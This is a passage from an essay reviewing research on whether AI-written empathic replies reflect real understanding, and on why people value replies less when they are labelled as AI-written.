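In most of these experiments, the people in trouble were imaginary, so a reply could sound right, but there were no real feelings to check it against. Yin and colleagues came closer to testing empathic accuracy because their participants knew their own situations and could tell whether a reply fitted them. Even so, a reply can fit what someone has written without showing any understanding of what they left out.

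A reply can also score well on the rating scales because of how it is written. In their last experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues had participants rate how much understanding each reply showed, which meant paraphrasing the experience, asking more about it or expressing understanding. A program can do all three without knowing why the event mattered. Nor are they necessary for understanding, since a person who understands a friend perfectly may do none of them.

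The psychologist Mark Thornton suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science article, that language models write good replies for much the same reason that the average of many people's guesses is better than most of the guesses. A model learns from the words of huge numbers of people comforting others, and their blunders tend to cancel out. If so, the replies contain a lot of understanding from people with ordinary human limits. This may explain why the replies are good, but it doesn't settle whether the model also understands, since people also learn from others how to console.

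The clearest evidence that feeling understood differs from being understood comes from experiments that change only who is said to have written a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies credited either to a person or to AI. Participants valued the replies more when they thought a person had written them. Any understanding that went into the replies was the same in both cases, so the difference can only reflect what participants believed about the writer. This result resembles the earlier finding that new mothers felt better understood by women with similar experience, even though those women were no more accurate in understanding them.

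### What the label changes

People may mark down replies labelled as AI because they think AI has never been afraid, hurt or lonely and so cannot share what they feel. Some results from Rubin and colleagues fit this explanation. According to ScienceBlog, the preference for human replies was strongest when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern, and largely disappeared when it only showed an understanding of the person's situation. People seem willing to believe that AI understands why they are upset, but doubt that it shares the feeling.

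*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) argues that an AI's claim to share a feeling is untruthful, however well it is worded. The observer could stay honest by telling the nurse why it thinks she skipped the check and asking whether that is right, without claiming to know how tired she feels.

General distrust of AI could also explain part of the label effect. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, AI, or a human working with AI. They rated the advice labelled human as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the advice labelled AI, but also as 0.28 standard deviations more reliable. A belief that AI has no feelings would not obviously make its medical advice seem less reliable. An experiment could separate the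 two explanations by crediting the same reply to AI, to a person who had been through something similar, and to a person who had not.

Studies of replies written with the help of AI show that people want more than a replier who shares their limits. In the medical experiment, advice from a human working with AI seemed no more empathic than advice from AI alone. European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues felt less positive about a person's reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. That person can still feel pain, gets tired and will die, but the recipients seem to doubt that the person meant the words or took any trouble over them. In the same research, some people chose to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once.
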